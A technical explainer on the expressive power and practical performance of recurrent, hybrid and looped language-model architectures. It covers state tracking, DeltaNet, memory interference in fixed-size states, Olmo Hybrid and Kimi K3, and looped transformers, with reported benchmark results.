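The developers of the sLSTM, a modern relative of the LSTM, had reported a perfect score on the second task, but Grazzi and colleagues couldn't reproduce that score.

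The change doesn't seem to harm ordinary language modelling. A modified DeltaNet with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, performed about as well as the original on general text and predicted code and mathematics better.

### When order matters

Negative factors help DeltaNet more than Mamba on the harder task because DeltaNet can also exchange parts of its state. With β doubled to 2 and the key (0.71, −0.71), its matrix becomes

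```
 0  1
 1  0
```

which swaps two numbers. For the three cups, one such step moves the ball from cup 1 to cup 2 or back. Grazzi and colleagues tested this with swaps among five objects. A DeltaNet with one layer and the wider range learned the task fully, while one with five layers and the original range managed sequences only slightly longer than those in training.

Mamba did badly even with negative factors because its matrices are diagonal. A diagonal matrix multiplies each number in the state separately, so applying several of them in a different order gives the same result. But the order of swaps matters. If the ball is under cup 1, swapping cups 1 and 2 and then cups 2 and 3 moves it to cup 3. Doing the swaps in the opposite order leaves it under cup 2.

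Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* that the added term b_t can't make up for this, even though adding and multiplying in different orders give different results. At finite precision, a single diagonal layer can track a set of reversible changes only if their order never matters, even when its factors are complex numbers. A network with more layers can track some changes whose order does matter, including shuffles of three objects. In experiments, though, networks with several layers often failed to learn such tasks.

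Permutation-diagonal networks can represent any system with N possible states in one layer of size N. Terzić and colleagues also tested them on a task in which English sentences of varying length described the changes in state. A transformer with added permutation-diagonal layers learned to track the system and handled sequences longer than those it was trained on. With diagonal layers instead, it failed even at the lengths in its training data.

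### A choice without attractors

Training will rarely produce a factor of exactly −1. With a factor of −0.98, the parity state keeps the correct sign but shrinks by 2% at each flip, so after 100 flips only 0.98^100, or about 0.13, is left. A stray input of 0.2 in the wrong direction would then reverse the answer, though it would not have done so at the start.

A nonlinear update can prevent the shrinkage. The function tanh(−2s) turns 0.96 into −0.96, and it turns a weakened 0.8 into −0.92, which is close to full strength. The values ±0.96 play the same role as the resting states of the one-neuron memory. A linear update can't have two separate attractors. If s and r are both resting states under the same input, then As + b = s and Ar + b = r. Averaging the two equations shows that the midpoint between s and r is also a resting state, and so is every other point on the line between them. If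 a disturbance pushes the state part of the way from s to r, the state therefore stays there.

In Makowski's terms, a linear layer can hold a choice passively but can't restore it. Later layers can treat 0.9 and 1.1 as the same choice when they read the state, but they don't write the corrected value back to it. The linear layer can get a clean copy only from its input, for example when the model restates its decision in text.

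The missing nonlinearity also matters for revision. In the toy rule for two competing Sokoban routes, the values of d and r had to stay between 0 and 1, and that limit is a nonlinearity. Without it, values of 0.52 and 0.50 reach about 10,486 and −10,485 after 20 ticks instead of settling at 1 and 0. A linear layer can revise in a more limited way if each option has its own place in the state. For example, a permutation-diagonal matrix could replace option 2 with option 3 on a blank step. But this requires a separate place for every situation in which the network might revise its choice, and a Sokoban board has far too many of them.

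### A hierarchy of problems

Complexity theory compares problems by the resources needed to solve them as the input gets longer. One such resource is depth. A computation can be represented as a circuit of simple gates, some of which need the results of others. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which is also the number of steps that must happen in order.

*Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to rank network designs. The table lists the classes from weakest to strongest, and each class contains the ones above it.

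| Class | What it allows | Networks | One of its hardest problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC0 | A fixed number of rounds, with gates that can take a majority vote of any number of inputs | Transformers, Mamba | — |
| NC1 | Rounds that grow with the logarithm of the length, with gates that read two inputs | Permutation-diagonal | Tracking shuffles of five objects |
| PNC1 | As NC1, but the gates add and multiply whole numbers, and a final check asks whether the result is positive | DeltaNet, RWKV-7 | Multiplying a long row of 3×3 matrices |
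| L | Any number of steps in order, with only enough memory for a few counters | Nonlinear, ordinary precision | Following a path through a graph |
| P | Any number of steps up to some fixed power of the length | Nonlinear, very high precision | Simulating any program that runs within that limit |

For transformers and Mamba, the class is only an upper limit. For example, parity belongs to TC0, but Mamba can't solve it for inputs of every length. Given suitable weights, each of the other designs can solve at least one of the hardest problems in its class. The class given for transformers assumes that they don't write out intermediate steps. The classes given for DeltaNet and RWKV-7 assume numbers whose precision can grow with the length of the text, and placement in L assumes that it grows slowly. Nonlinear networks reach P only if precision grows much faster, which real chips don't support.

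The ranking also shows how many sequential rounds of computation each design needs in training. For texts of 64,000 to a million tokens, Merrill and colleagues estimate about 16 to 20 rounds for a transformer, where the number grows with the logarithm of the text's length. DeltaNet and RWKV-7 need about three times as many. The best known method for nonlinear networks needs the square of the logarithm, or 256 to 400 rounds.

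Most of these separations depend on unproven assumptions. A transformer is unable to track shuffles of five objects only if TC0 is smaller than NC1. The gap between permutation-diagonal networks and DeltaNet exists only if NC1 is smaller than PNC1. Linear networks fail on graph paths only if no circuit of nearly logarithmic depth can solve that problem. If someone found such a circuit, the advantage of nonlinear recurrence would shrink, but so would the obstacle to training it in parallel. The proofs about parity and about order in a single diagonal layer don't depend on unproven assumptions.

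### Paths and matrix products

Merrill and colleagues tested their theory on two of the hard problems. In the graph problem, the network reads a starting point, a list of one-way links and a target, and must determine whether the links lead from start to target. Each point has at most one outgoing link and the links come in order, so it is enough to remember the point reached so far. For example, with a start at 2, a target at 6 and the links 1→3, 2→4, 3→5 and 4→6, that point changes from 2 to 4 to 6, so the answer is yes.

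The update checks whether the current point, stored in the state, is where the input link begins and, if so, moves to the point where the link ends. A linear network could make the same move with a matrix if its state had one entry for every point, but the graph may have more points than the state has entries. A nonlinear network can instead store the point's number and compare it directly with the input.

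The researchers trained the networks on 70,000 graphs with up to 100 points. All the designs did well on new graphs in that size range. On graphs with up to 300 points, the nonlinear network stayed almost perfect, while the transformer, Mamba, DeltaNet and RWKV-7 got much worse. The matrix problem was to multiply long sequences of 3×3 matrices. The nonlinear network, DeltaNet and RWKV-7 did well, even on sequences longer than those in training, and the transformer and Mamba did much worse.

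Both results fit the theory but don't prove it, because a network can also fail on longer inputs because of its training. For example, Ebrahimi and colleagues found that small transformers struggled to learn parity even at lengths their layers could handle.

### What parallel training rules out

Mozer and colleagues write that any model that can process a whole text in parallel during training is limited in how it can update its state. Later in the paper, they accept that DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues trains in parallel yet can express more than a transformer.

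The two statements are compatible because computations described as "parallel" can take different numbers of rounds. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and updates that must be made in order can need more layers than it has. A linear recurrence carries its state from token to token within one layer. During training, merging the steps inside that layer takes 12 rounds for 4,096 tokens and 20 for a million, so the number of rounds grows with the length of the text. DeltaNet can track swaps among a fixed set of cups however long the text is, provided its precision holds.

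The limit Mozer and colleagues describe appears when the update can be any function, as the graph problem illustrates. Their remark that networks with linear updates are no more expressive than transformers applies to diagonal designs like Mamba. Linear networks also share a weakness with transformers, because results pass only from lower layers to higher ones unless the model writes them in its output.

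### Nonlinear recurrence at larger sizes

Several groups have tried to make nonlinear recurrence practical for language models. *xLSTM* (2024) introduced two successors to the LSTM. The sLSTM has a nonlinear update and stores its state as a list of numbers, while the mLSTM has a linear update and stores its state as a table. The researchers compared the speed of versions with 1.3 billion parameters, including one that mixed the two types. The larger model in *xLSTM 7B* (2025) uses only the mLSTM, which trains fully in parallel, so it isn't an example of nonlinear recurrence at that size.

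*ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to train nonlinear recurrent networks in parallel. It uses Newton's method, starting with a guess at every state in the sequence and replacing the nonlinear update around each guess with a linear approximation. The result is a linear recurrence, which can be solved in parallel by merging steps in pairs, and the solution becomes the next guess. Each round makes at least one more state exact, so the method eventually gets every state right, but it saves time only if a few rounds are enough. For the networks in this study, three rounds were enough, and the method ran up to 665 times faster than computing the states in order.

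The researchers trained modified LSTMs and GRUs with about 7 billion parameters and compared them with Mamba-2 and a transformer by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Mamba-2 scored 8.62, the LSTM 9.16, the GRU 9.19 and the transformer 9.55. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options, all four scored between 23% and 27%, no better than guessing, so the comparison provides little evidence about harder abilities. In a separate test of single-layer models, the LSTM and GRU both solved parity, while Mamba-2 and the transformer scored 51% and 53%.

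To make the method affordable, Danieli and colleagues had to make the networks' state matrices diagonal. Each neuron then sees only its own past within the recurrent layer, and only later layers mix the neurons' results. Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *M²RNN*, object that this substantially reduces what the recurrence can express. They kept the full matrix and computed the steps in order:

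Z_t = tanh(H_{t-1} W + k_t v_tᵀ)

H_t = f_t H_{t-1} + (1 − f_t) Z_t

The state H is a table, as in linear attention, and the forget gate f depends only on the input. Mishra and colleagues argue that older nonlinear networks did badly on language mainly because their states were too small. An Elman network with d numbers in its state needs d² weights to update them, so doubling the size of the state quadruples the number of these weights.

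They trained models with 7 billion parameters, of which 1.1 billion were active for any one token, on 100 billion tokens. These are the perplexities on Wikipedia text:

| Recurrent or attention layer | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Plain nonlinear recurrence | 17.65 |
| Transformer | 14.94 |
| GRU | 14.80 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 13.89 |
| M²RNN | 13.80 |
| Mamba-2 | 13.73 |

The larger state closed most of the gap, but the nonlinear update by itself had no clear advantage over the best linear updates. It helped more in models that also had some attention layers, where replacing Gated DeltaNet with M²RNN lowered perplexity from 13.51 to 13.00. Replacing just one Gated DeltaNet layer lowered it to 13.07 and slowed training by at most 6%.

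Mishra and colleagues trained networks to track shuffles of three objects on sequences of 128 steps and tested them on up to 512. M²RNN and the GRU stayed at least 99.5% accurate. Gated DeltaNet failed to learn the task even with negative eigenvalues. Its matrix isn't diagonal, although the paper groups it with the diagonal models. A better explanation for its failure is that cycling three objects takes two swaps, and Gated DeltaNet makes only one per token. DeltaProduct, a related design that makes two, was nearly perfect up to 256 steps and then declined, so having enough swaps didn't guarantee that the network learned a rule that holds on longer sequences.

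*Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (2026) describes a way to train a recurrent network mostly on single steps instead of whole sequences. A transformer first learns to compress the text so far into a fixed-size memory, from which a second network must predict what follows. The recurrent network then learns to produce the next memory from the current one and the next token. The computer can train on all the steps at once, and no learning signal has to travel back through hundreds of updates. On five synthetic tasks, including one that required tracking a stack of items, this method beat backpropagation through time in every setting.

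But when the network runs by itself, it has to use its own memories, and small errors build up. The researchers correct this with a second phase of training that computes the steps in order. The transformer also limits what the first phase can teach, because it can't supply correct memories for changes it can't track. The language experiments used simple children's stories, processed one text character at a time, so it remains unclear whether the method works for large models.

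## What a fixed-size state forgets, and models that add attention

A recurrent network can keep a running value up to date through a text of any length, but it often can't repeat an earlier sentence word for word. Its state is the same size after 30,000 tokens as after 30, so new content shares space with what is already stored. *Which tokens does a hybrid model predict better?* (Ai2, 2026) calls this kind of memory compressed and lossy. Hybrid models compensate with some attention layers, which keep a separate entry for every token.

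### How many pairs a table can hold

DeltaNet and its relatives store values in a table under keys, and two keys interfere unless they are at right angles. If each key consists of two numbers, only two keys can be at right angles to each other. Suppose the table holds 5 under the key (1, 0) and 9 under (0, 1). Any third key overlaps with at least one of these. A lookup with (0.6, 0.8), for example, returns 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 9, or 10.2, although the network has stored nothing under that key. If the network now writes 2 there, using the delta rule with β at 1, it corrects that entry and damages the other two:

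| Key | Lookup before | Lookup after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 5 | 0.08 |
| (0, 1) | 9 | 2.44 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 10.2 | 2 |

In the same way, a table with keys of 96 numbers can hold at most 96 pairs without interference. Olmo Hybrid, a model with 7 billion parameters that Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) present in *Olmo Hybrid*, uses keys of this size. Each of its recurrent layers has 30 heads, which are separate tables that work in parallel. A text of 32,768 tokens has 341 tokens for every pair that one head can hold. Even if all 30 heads stored different pairs, a layer could hold only 2,880, about 9% of the number of tokens.

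Interference usually builds up gradually. If the keys point in random directions and β is always 1, each write removes on average 1/96 of what is left of an older value. About 37% of the value remains after 96 more writes, and about half a percent after 500. A trained network can keep important items longer by giving them keys that overlap little with other keys, and by setting β close to 0 for tokens that don't matter.

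### Storage and addressing

The layer has enough storage for a text of this length. Its tables contain 30 × 96 × 192 numbers (each value consists of 192 numbers), or about 0.55 million, which at 16 bits each is 8.8 million bits. At about 17 bits per token, the whole text takes about 557,000 bits, roughly a sixteenth of that. The layer would run out of storage only at around 520,000 tokens.

Getting one item back out is hard because a lookup returns a weighted sum of everything in the table, with weights that depend on how much the keys overlap.

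Attention has the same shortage of directions, since its keys typically have only about 128 numbers. But it stores every pair separately and passes the scores through an exponential function before it mixes the values. If the right key scores 20 and each of the 32,767 others scores 5, the exponential gives the right key 99% of the weight. If the weights were proportional to the scores, the right key would get about 0.01%.

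A recurrent network filters its input on arrival, so the timing of a question also matters. If someone asks for the 36th entry of a list and then reads the list out, the network needs to store only that entry. If the list comes first, the network needs to store every entry.

Holding a decision is therefore easier than general recall, because the network can give the decision its own key when it makes it. The reasons behind the decision are harder to keep. Bratman's traveller can remember "cab at six" without remembering the bus timetable, but needs the timetable again if no cab comes. Similarly, a fixed-size state may be enough to preserve a decision but lack the information the network needs to revise it.

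### Copying and recall in practice

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi et al., 2024) compared transformers with state-space models, the family of linear recurrent networks that includes Mamba, and found that transformers were better at copying. Arora and colleagues argued the same year that poor recall explains most of the gap in text prediction between linear recurrent networks and transformers.

A fixed-size state limits what a recurrent network can copy. A state of b bits can take at most 2^b different values. If there are more possible texts than that, at least two of them leave the network in the same state, and it can't copy both correctly.

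Real networks fail long before they reach this limit. Merrill and colleagues trained small networks to read short pieces of code containing a list of bits and a position, then give the bit at that position. A network with only Gated DeltaNet layers was right 83% of the time with 64 bits and 68% with 128, when guessing would give 50%. The transformer stayed nearly perfect. Eight 16-bit numbers are enough to store 128 bits, so the network failed either to learn a good way of storing the bits or to look up the right one.

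Larger models without attention show a similar decline on RULER, a standard benchmark for long texts. Falcon Mamba has 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 6 trillion tokens, both similar to Olmo Hybrid. It scored 68.2 on texts of 4,000 tokens, 23.8 at 16,000 and 0 at 64,000, while Olmo Hybrid fell from 92.7 to 85.0 over the same range. The *xLSTM 7B* model, which was trained on about 2 trillion tokens, scored 28.6 at 4,000 and 12.4 at 16,000. These models differ in training data as well as design, so the differences in their scores can't be attributed to recurrence alone.

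*Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) gives a fairer comparison of three 1-billion-parameter models trained on the same data: a transformer, a hybrid, and a purely recurrent model with only Gated DeltaNet layers. It measures each model's loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Late in training, the recurrent model and the transformer had about the same average loss. The recurrent model did better on nouns, verbs and similar words that didn't repeat earlier text. But where the text repeated a run of five tokens, the recurrent model's loss was 0.10 to 0.20 higher, so the transformer gave the right token a probability about 11% to 22% higher.

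By 2026, a purely recurrent model could match a transformer of this size on average but was still clearly worse at repeating text from its input.

### Olmo Hybrid

Merrill and colleagues built Olmo Hybrid to match the transformer Olmo 3 7B as closely as possible. In three of every four layers, Olmo 3 uses sliding-window attention, which covers only the latest 4,096 tokens. Olmo Hybrid replaces those layers with Gated DeltaNet layers that allow negative eigenvalues. Every fourth layer has full attention in both models. Ai2's *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* (2026) explains that attention layers at regular intervals keep information from getting stuck in the recurrent state.

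The experiment therefore compares a recurrent state with a window on recent text. Both models keep full attention, so the experiment doesn't show that a recurrent state can replace it.

The designs need very different amounts of memory. These figures are for one layer, with the full-attention rows calculated for a text of 32,768 tokens:

| Layer | Numbers stored | Memory | Relative to Gated DeltaNet |
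|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention, 32 sets of keys and values | 268.4 million | 512 MiB | 485 times |
| Full attention, 8 shared sets | 67.1 million | 128 MiB | 121 times |
| Sliding window of 4,096 tokens, 8 shared sets | 8.39 million | 16 MiB | 15.2 times |
| Gated DeltaNet | 0.55 million | 1.05 MiB | 1 |

A hybrid of three recurrent layers and one full-attention layer of the largest kind needs about 515 MiB of memory. More than 99% of that is the attention layer's record of individual tokens.

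Olmo Hybrid needed 49% fewer training tokens than Olmo 3 to reach the same score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and 35% fewer to reach the same loss on a sample of web text. Merrill and colleagues used smaller models, with up to 1 billion parameters, to project that a transformer needs about 1.3 times as many tokens as a hybrid at 1 billion parameters and 1.9 times as many at 70 billion.

Its lead varied with the subject and the stage of training. Mid-training, a shorter phase on selected data, follows the main run. Post-training then teaches the model to reason in writing and follow instructions. AIME is a mathematics competition.

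| Stage | Test | Olmo 3 | Olmo Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before mid-training | Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 |
| Before mid-training | Code | 19.6 | 17.1 |
| After mid-training | Code | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| After training on written reasoning | MMLU | 74.9 | 80.5 |
| After training on written reasoning | AIME 2024 | 69.6 | 66.2 |
| After the last stage, for direct answers | MMLU | 69.1 | 73.6 |
| After the last stage, for direct answers | AIME 2024 | 23.5 | 10.1 |

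The hybrid kept its lead in knowledge but fell behind in extended reasoning. Merrill and colleagues suspect that the causes are the post-training data, which Ai2 had prepared for Olmo 3, and software that handles recurrent layers less well. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, a blog post by one of the model's developers, adds that different base models may learn best from different teacher models. Nobody has tested these explanations, so a weakness in the design could still be the cause.

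### Longer texts

The main RULER scores on texts of 64,000 tokens are 85.0 for Olmo Hybrid and 70.9 for Olmo 3, but the two models were prepared for long texts by different methods. Olmo 3 marks the position of each token by rotating its keys. YaRN, the method used for Olmo 3, adjusts these rotations to work over longer distances, while DroPE, used for Olmo Hybrid, removes them. Merrill and colleagues expected removal to suit a hybrid because its recurrent layers process the tokens in order anyway.

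| Model | Method | 4k | 8k | 16k | 32k | 64k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | YaRN | 95.8 | 89.3 | 83.2 | 78.9 | 70.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid | YaRN | 92.8 | 91.3 | 90.0 | 84.7 | 76.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid | DroPE | 92.2 | 89.8 | 88.4 | 86.2 | 85.0 |

When both models use the same method, the hybrid leads by 6 points at 64,000 tokens. Switching the hybrid to DroPE adds the other 8.1 points, but the comparison doesn't include Olmo 3 with DroPE. Elsewhere, the same paper reports a score of 67.8 for Olmo 3 at this length, which would widen the gap slightly. The transformer is ahead on the shortest texts.

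### Keeping track and looking up together

Some problems need both a running state and exact recall. Suppose a program contains the list 0, 1, 0, 0, with positions numbered from 0, and sets a to 3 and c to 1. It then swaps a and c and asks for the list entry at position a. After the swap, a is 1, and the entry at position 1 is 1. With many swaps and a long list, a network has to track the value of a through the swaps and then retrieve one exact entry.

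Merrill and colleagues prove that a hybrid can solve this problem at any length. Its recurrent layers can track the swaps, and an attention layer can then look up the entry. A recurrent network alone can't store an arbitrarily long list, and a transformer alone can't track arbitrarily many swaps if TC0 is smaller than NC1. In their experiments, the hybrid stayed essentially perfect with up to 128 swaps and 128 bits, while the recurrent network and the transformer got worse.

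They also suggest why Olmo Hybrid learned faster. On their account, predicting text consists of many small tasks, which a model learns one at a time. If a design can't express the general solution to a task, the model has to learn something like a large table of special cases, which takes more examples. A design that can express more tasks should therefore need less data.

Models with Gated DeltaNet did better than models with Mamba-2, which can express less, and this supports the explanation. Another result counts against it. Without negative eigenvalues, the hybrid's accuracy on the combined problem dropped to 57%, close to guessing, but its performance on ordinary language tasks hardly changed. At 1 billion parameters, hybrids with and without negative eigenvalues scored 0.669 and 0.667 bits per byte, where lower is better. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that some other benefit of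 Gated DeltaNet may be responsible. There is good evidence that this hybrid learns from less data, but only weak evidence that better state tracking is the reason.

### Token by token

To find out which predictions improve, Li and Merrill gave Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid the same passages and compared their losses at every token. The passages included books, news, Wikipedia, scientific papers, Python, HTML and LaTeX.

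In prose, the hybrid's advantage averaged 0.038 on content words, such as nouns and verbs, and 0.024 on function words, such as "the" and "of". This means it assigned the correct word a relatively higher probability, by about 3.9% for content words and 2.4% for function words. In all seven kinds of text, the advantage was larger on opening brackets, which begin something new, than on closing brackets, whose type the earlier text already determines.

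The advantage was only 0.0025 on tokens that completed a repeated run of five tokens, compared with 0.032 over all tokens in the same test. Attention can find the earlier occurrence and retrieve the token that came next, so a running state adds little.

These averages don't show what computation each prediction needs, so Li and Merrill also wrote three kinds of artificial passage. They varied the distance between the clue and the answer from 32 to 1,024 tokens.

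| What the passage contains | What the model must supply | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Two people of different genders, each with a role | The pronoun for the person in a given role | Hybrid |
| Two people, each with an attribute | The name of the person with a given attribute | Hybrid |
| An opening bracket or tag | The matching closing one | Transformer |

All three depend on earlier text, so distance alone doesn't explain the split. Olmo 3's 4,096-token window doesn't explain it either, because every clue was well inside the window.

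Li and Merrill hypothesize that the recurrent layers help a model follow the situation a text describes, such as who is present and who has what. Their artificial passages can't confirm this because nobody in them changes role or attribute, so a single lookup could supply the right answer without any update. The hybrid may be better at tying a person to a role without being better at tracking change.

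The statistical patterns are also small. Together, the factors Li and Merrill measured, including word type, text type and repetition, explain only about 0.2% of the variation from token to token. The main patterns did reappear in a separate pair of Nvidia models whose recurrent layers use Mamba-2.

### Hybrids in use

Several widely used families of models now combine recurrent layers with attention. LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen models have combined Gated DeltaNet with attention from version 3.5 through 3.8. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 125 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active for each token, and three recurrent layers for every attention layer. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) explains that the model keeps attention layers because a state of limited size can't easily reproduce exact earlier tokens.

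The team also compared models with 25 billion parameters. The hybrid beat a transformer with full attention in every layer on eight of nine benchmarks, including a mathematics test where it scored 54.0 against 49.4. It lost on one of the two coding tests, 49.7 to 51.0. This complements the Olmo result because the transformer here had no sliding windows.

The Chinese company Moonshot uses a similar design on a much larger scale. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2025) introduced Kimi Delta Attention, a recurrent layer related to Gated DeltaNet, and reported that a hybrid built on it outperformed full attention in matched comparisons. Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3 (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that uses these layers and accepts up to a million tokens. The company offers K3 to app users and programmers.

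K3 has 69 recurrent layers and 24 attention layers, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. Each recurrent head stores a 128 by 128 table of numbers (codepointer, *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*). The table can hold at most 128 key-value pairs without interference, so a full context contains about 7,800 tokens for each pair it can hold.

Both companies have since made the attention layers more selective. In Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in November 2026, each of the 24 attention layers reads at most 2,048 earlier positions per token. The model can read different positions for the next token, so the full record remains available. Raschka also lists GLM-5.3-Flash as a hybrid, and Interconnects adds Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano and IBM's Granite 4, which use Mamba layers.

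Whether the leading closed models are hybrids is unknown. In March 2026, Interconnects gave roughly even odds that at least one of the three main families was recurrent, but called this a total guess.

The hybrids in use don't necessarily have the recurrent layers that track state best. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next keeps β between 0 and 1, which rules out negative eigenvalues, and Merrill and colleagues note that Kimi Linear left them out too. In their small-scale test of tracking variables through 128 updates, a hybrid without negative eigenvalues was right 36% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A large model can do better by writing out intermediate steps, but its recurrent layers alone may not track much that changes in this way.

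These models also depend on their text as much as transformers do. Kimi warns that K3's output may become highly unstable if the surrounding program doesn't pass back all of K3's earlier reasoning. Like the LSTM in the hangman proof, K3 computes its recurrent state only from the text it receives. If K3 chose a secret word in its private reasoning and the program then discarded that reasoning, its 69 recurrent layers wouldn't preserve the word unless the program saved their state and loaded it again at the next turn.

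## Looped models and reasoning that is not written down

A language model can compute for longer before it produces a token by passing some of its activations through its layers again. Designers have put this loop in several places. In some designs the loop only adds computation for the current token, while in others it also carries information forward to the next one.

Mozer and colleagues classify the designs by where the loop runs and by how many input tokens the model reads per recurrent step. Recurrence in depth repeats layers at the same token, recurrence in step passes activations from one token to the next, and some designs combine the two. A step counts as recurrent only if it has to wait for the previous one even during training.

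| Where the loop runs | Many tokens per step | One token per step | Several steps per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Looped transformers | Recirculation | (no known example) |
| Step | Block-recurrent transformers | DeltaNet, Mamba, RWKV-7 | DeltaProduct |
| Depth and step | Recurrent memory transformer | T²MLR | Coconut |

Looped transformers belong in the first column because, during training, each pass through the loop processes a whole text at once. DeltaNet and Mamba fit the strict definition less well because a computer can merge their steps in pairs.

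### Running the same layers again

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a looped model called Huginn with 3.5 billion parameters. It has only eight layers. Two of them (P) turn the text x into activations e, four (R) form the loop, and the last two (C) turn the final state into probabilities for the next token:

e = P(x)

s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}), for i = 1 to r

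p = C(s_r)

The state s starts as random numbers, and the loop receives e again on every pass. When r is 32, a token goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. In training, the number of loops varied at random around an average of 32, and gradients were propagated back through only the last eight loops.

A model trained with a loop may not use it. In the first attempt to train Huginn, the state became the same for every token. In the second, the model learned to ignore the incoming state, so it predicted text equally well with one loop or 32. The third attempt worked. When it could also write out its steps, the finished model solved none of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K with one loop and 42% with 32.

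Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, loop the entire stack of layers instead. Their Ouro models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, were trained on 7.7 trillion tokens and normally run four loops. After each loop, a small gate gives a probability of stopping. If it gives 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 after the first three loops, the total chance of having stopped rises from 0.10 to 0.37 to 0.75. With a threshold of 0.7 on this total, the model stops after the third loop. Easy tokens can therefore take fewer loops than hard ones.

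### What a loop is worth

Zhu and colleagues report that the two Ouro models match ordinary transformers with 4 and 8 billion parameters on most benchmarks. But running 2.6 billion parameters four times takes about as much computation as running 10.4 billion once, so looping saves memory for the weights rather than computation. In their controlled experiments, looped and ordinary models both stored about 2 bits of factual information per parameter, but the looped models were better at combining facts.

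Huginn's results need a similar correction. Geiping and colleagues compared it with a copy that went through the loop only once, after both had seen 180 billion tokens. Huginn solved 10.2% of the GSM8K problems and the copy solved 2.2%, but Huginn used 132 layers per token and the copy used eight. Huginn's full training run, on about 800 billion tokens, took nearly as much computation per token as training a transformer with 32 billion parameters. The fully trained model did about as well on most standard tests as the first OLMo model with 7 billion parameters, which saw 2.5 trillion tokens. Multiplying these parameter counts by the number of tokens gives Huginn about one and a half times as much training computation as OLMo. Huginn was far better at mathematics, though its training data also contained an unusual amount of mathematics and code.

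For a comparison at equal cost, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 small models with one, two, four or eight loops. They fitted a formula for the size of the ordinary model that would reach the same loss on the same number of tokens:

equivalent size = N_once + r^0.46 × N_loop

N_once counts the parameters outside the loop and N_loop those inside it. One of the paper's examples is a model with 410 million parameters and four loops. Apart from a small layer that feeds the input back in, about 200 million parameters are outside the loop and 200 million inside. Since 4^0.46 is about 1.9, the model is as good as an ordinary one with 200 + 1.9 × 200 = 580 million parameters. But training it takes as much compute as training an ordinary one with 200 + 4 × 200 = 1,000 million.

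When trained with the same amount of compute, looped models predict text worse than ordinary models. In a larger run with four loops, the looped model's loss was 0.061 higher, which means the ordinary model gave the right token a probability about 6% higher on average. Schwethelm and colleagues note that looped models compare more favorably on reasoning tests, where earlier studies using equal compute found that they match or outperform ordinary models.

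*Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) reports that Ouro-2.6B, a looped model, scored 26.7% on the 2026 AIME mathematics competition after reinforcement learning that rewarded the intermediate loops as well as the answer. Qwen3-4B, a larger ordinary transformer that uses less computation per token, scored 3.3%. Those scores correspond to eight correct answers and one, out of 30 problems. The two models also had different reinforcement learning, so looping may not account for the whole difference.

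### Deeper at one token, no further along the text

Looping gives a transformer more layers for each token, but by itself it doesn't carry an evolving state along the text. The ball under the three cups shows why. Suppose a transformer has two layers and loops them twice, and follows the swaps one at a time:

```
 loop 2, layer 2                                  cup 2
 loop 2, layer 1                        cup 1
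 loop 1, layer 2              cup 3
 loop 1, layer 1    cup 2
                  swap 1-2  swap 2-3  swap 1-3  swap 1-2
```

The ball's position moves up with every swap, as it did without loops, and a fifth swap would need a third loop. Mozer and colleagues conclude that looping raises the limit on depth but doesn't remove it. With 32 loops, Huginn could make at most 132 such updates, unless it combined some of them in advance.

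To process any number of swaps, a model needs a path from a deep layer at one token to a shallow layer at the next. The result of each swap can then re-enter near the bottom, so two layers are enough.

### Carrying activations forward

Hao and colleagues introduced Coconut in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2025). Instead of turning the model's last activation into a token, Coconut feeds it back in as the next input, which they call a continuous thought. The model can take several of these steps before it returns to text, so it can reason in sequence without writing anything. Each thought depends on the previous one, so the steps can't run in parallel during training. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) left this kind of design out of their pretraining comparison in *T²MLR* for that reason.

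T²MLR keeps the text and adds a second channel beside it. At each token, the model saves the activation from a deep middle layer and mixes it into an earlier layer at the next token, using gates much like those in an LSTM. The saved list of numbers, R, follows

R_t = normalise(h_t + R_{t-1})

where h_t is the deep activation at token t.

Cai and colleagues train on many tokens at once by guessing every R in the text, running the middle layers to improve the guesses, and repeating this, usually 16 times. Each round passes information one token further along the new path, so the method trains the path over stretches of about 16 tokens. The learning signal goes back through only four rounds.

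One test of T²MLR required both tracking and recall. The model read a dictionary that gave a four-letter string for each of the 120 arrangements of five objects. It then read a series of shuffles and had to report the arrangement after each shuffle, along with its string. A four-layer T²MLR was almost perfect on series of up to 32 shuffles, the longest in its training. An LSTM and a transformer of the same size failed to learn the task, even with more than twice as many training steps.

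The gains on ordinary language were smaller. These are average scores on seven standard tests for models with about 135 million parameters, all trained on the same 10 billion tokens:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Transformer | 42.83 |
| Middle layers looped three times | 42.68 |
| All layers looped twice | 42.99 |
| T²MLR, path covering all layers | 43.36 |
| T²MLR, path covering six middle layers | 44.14 |

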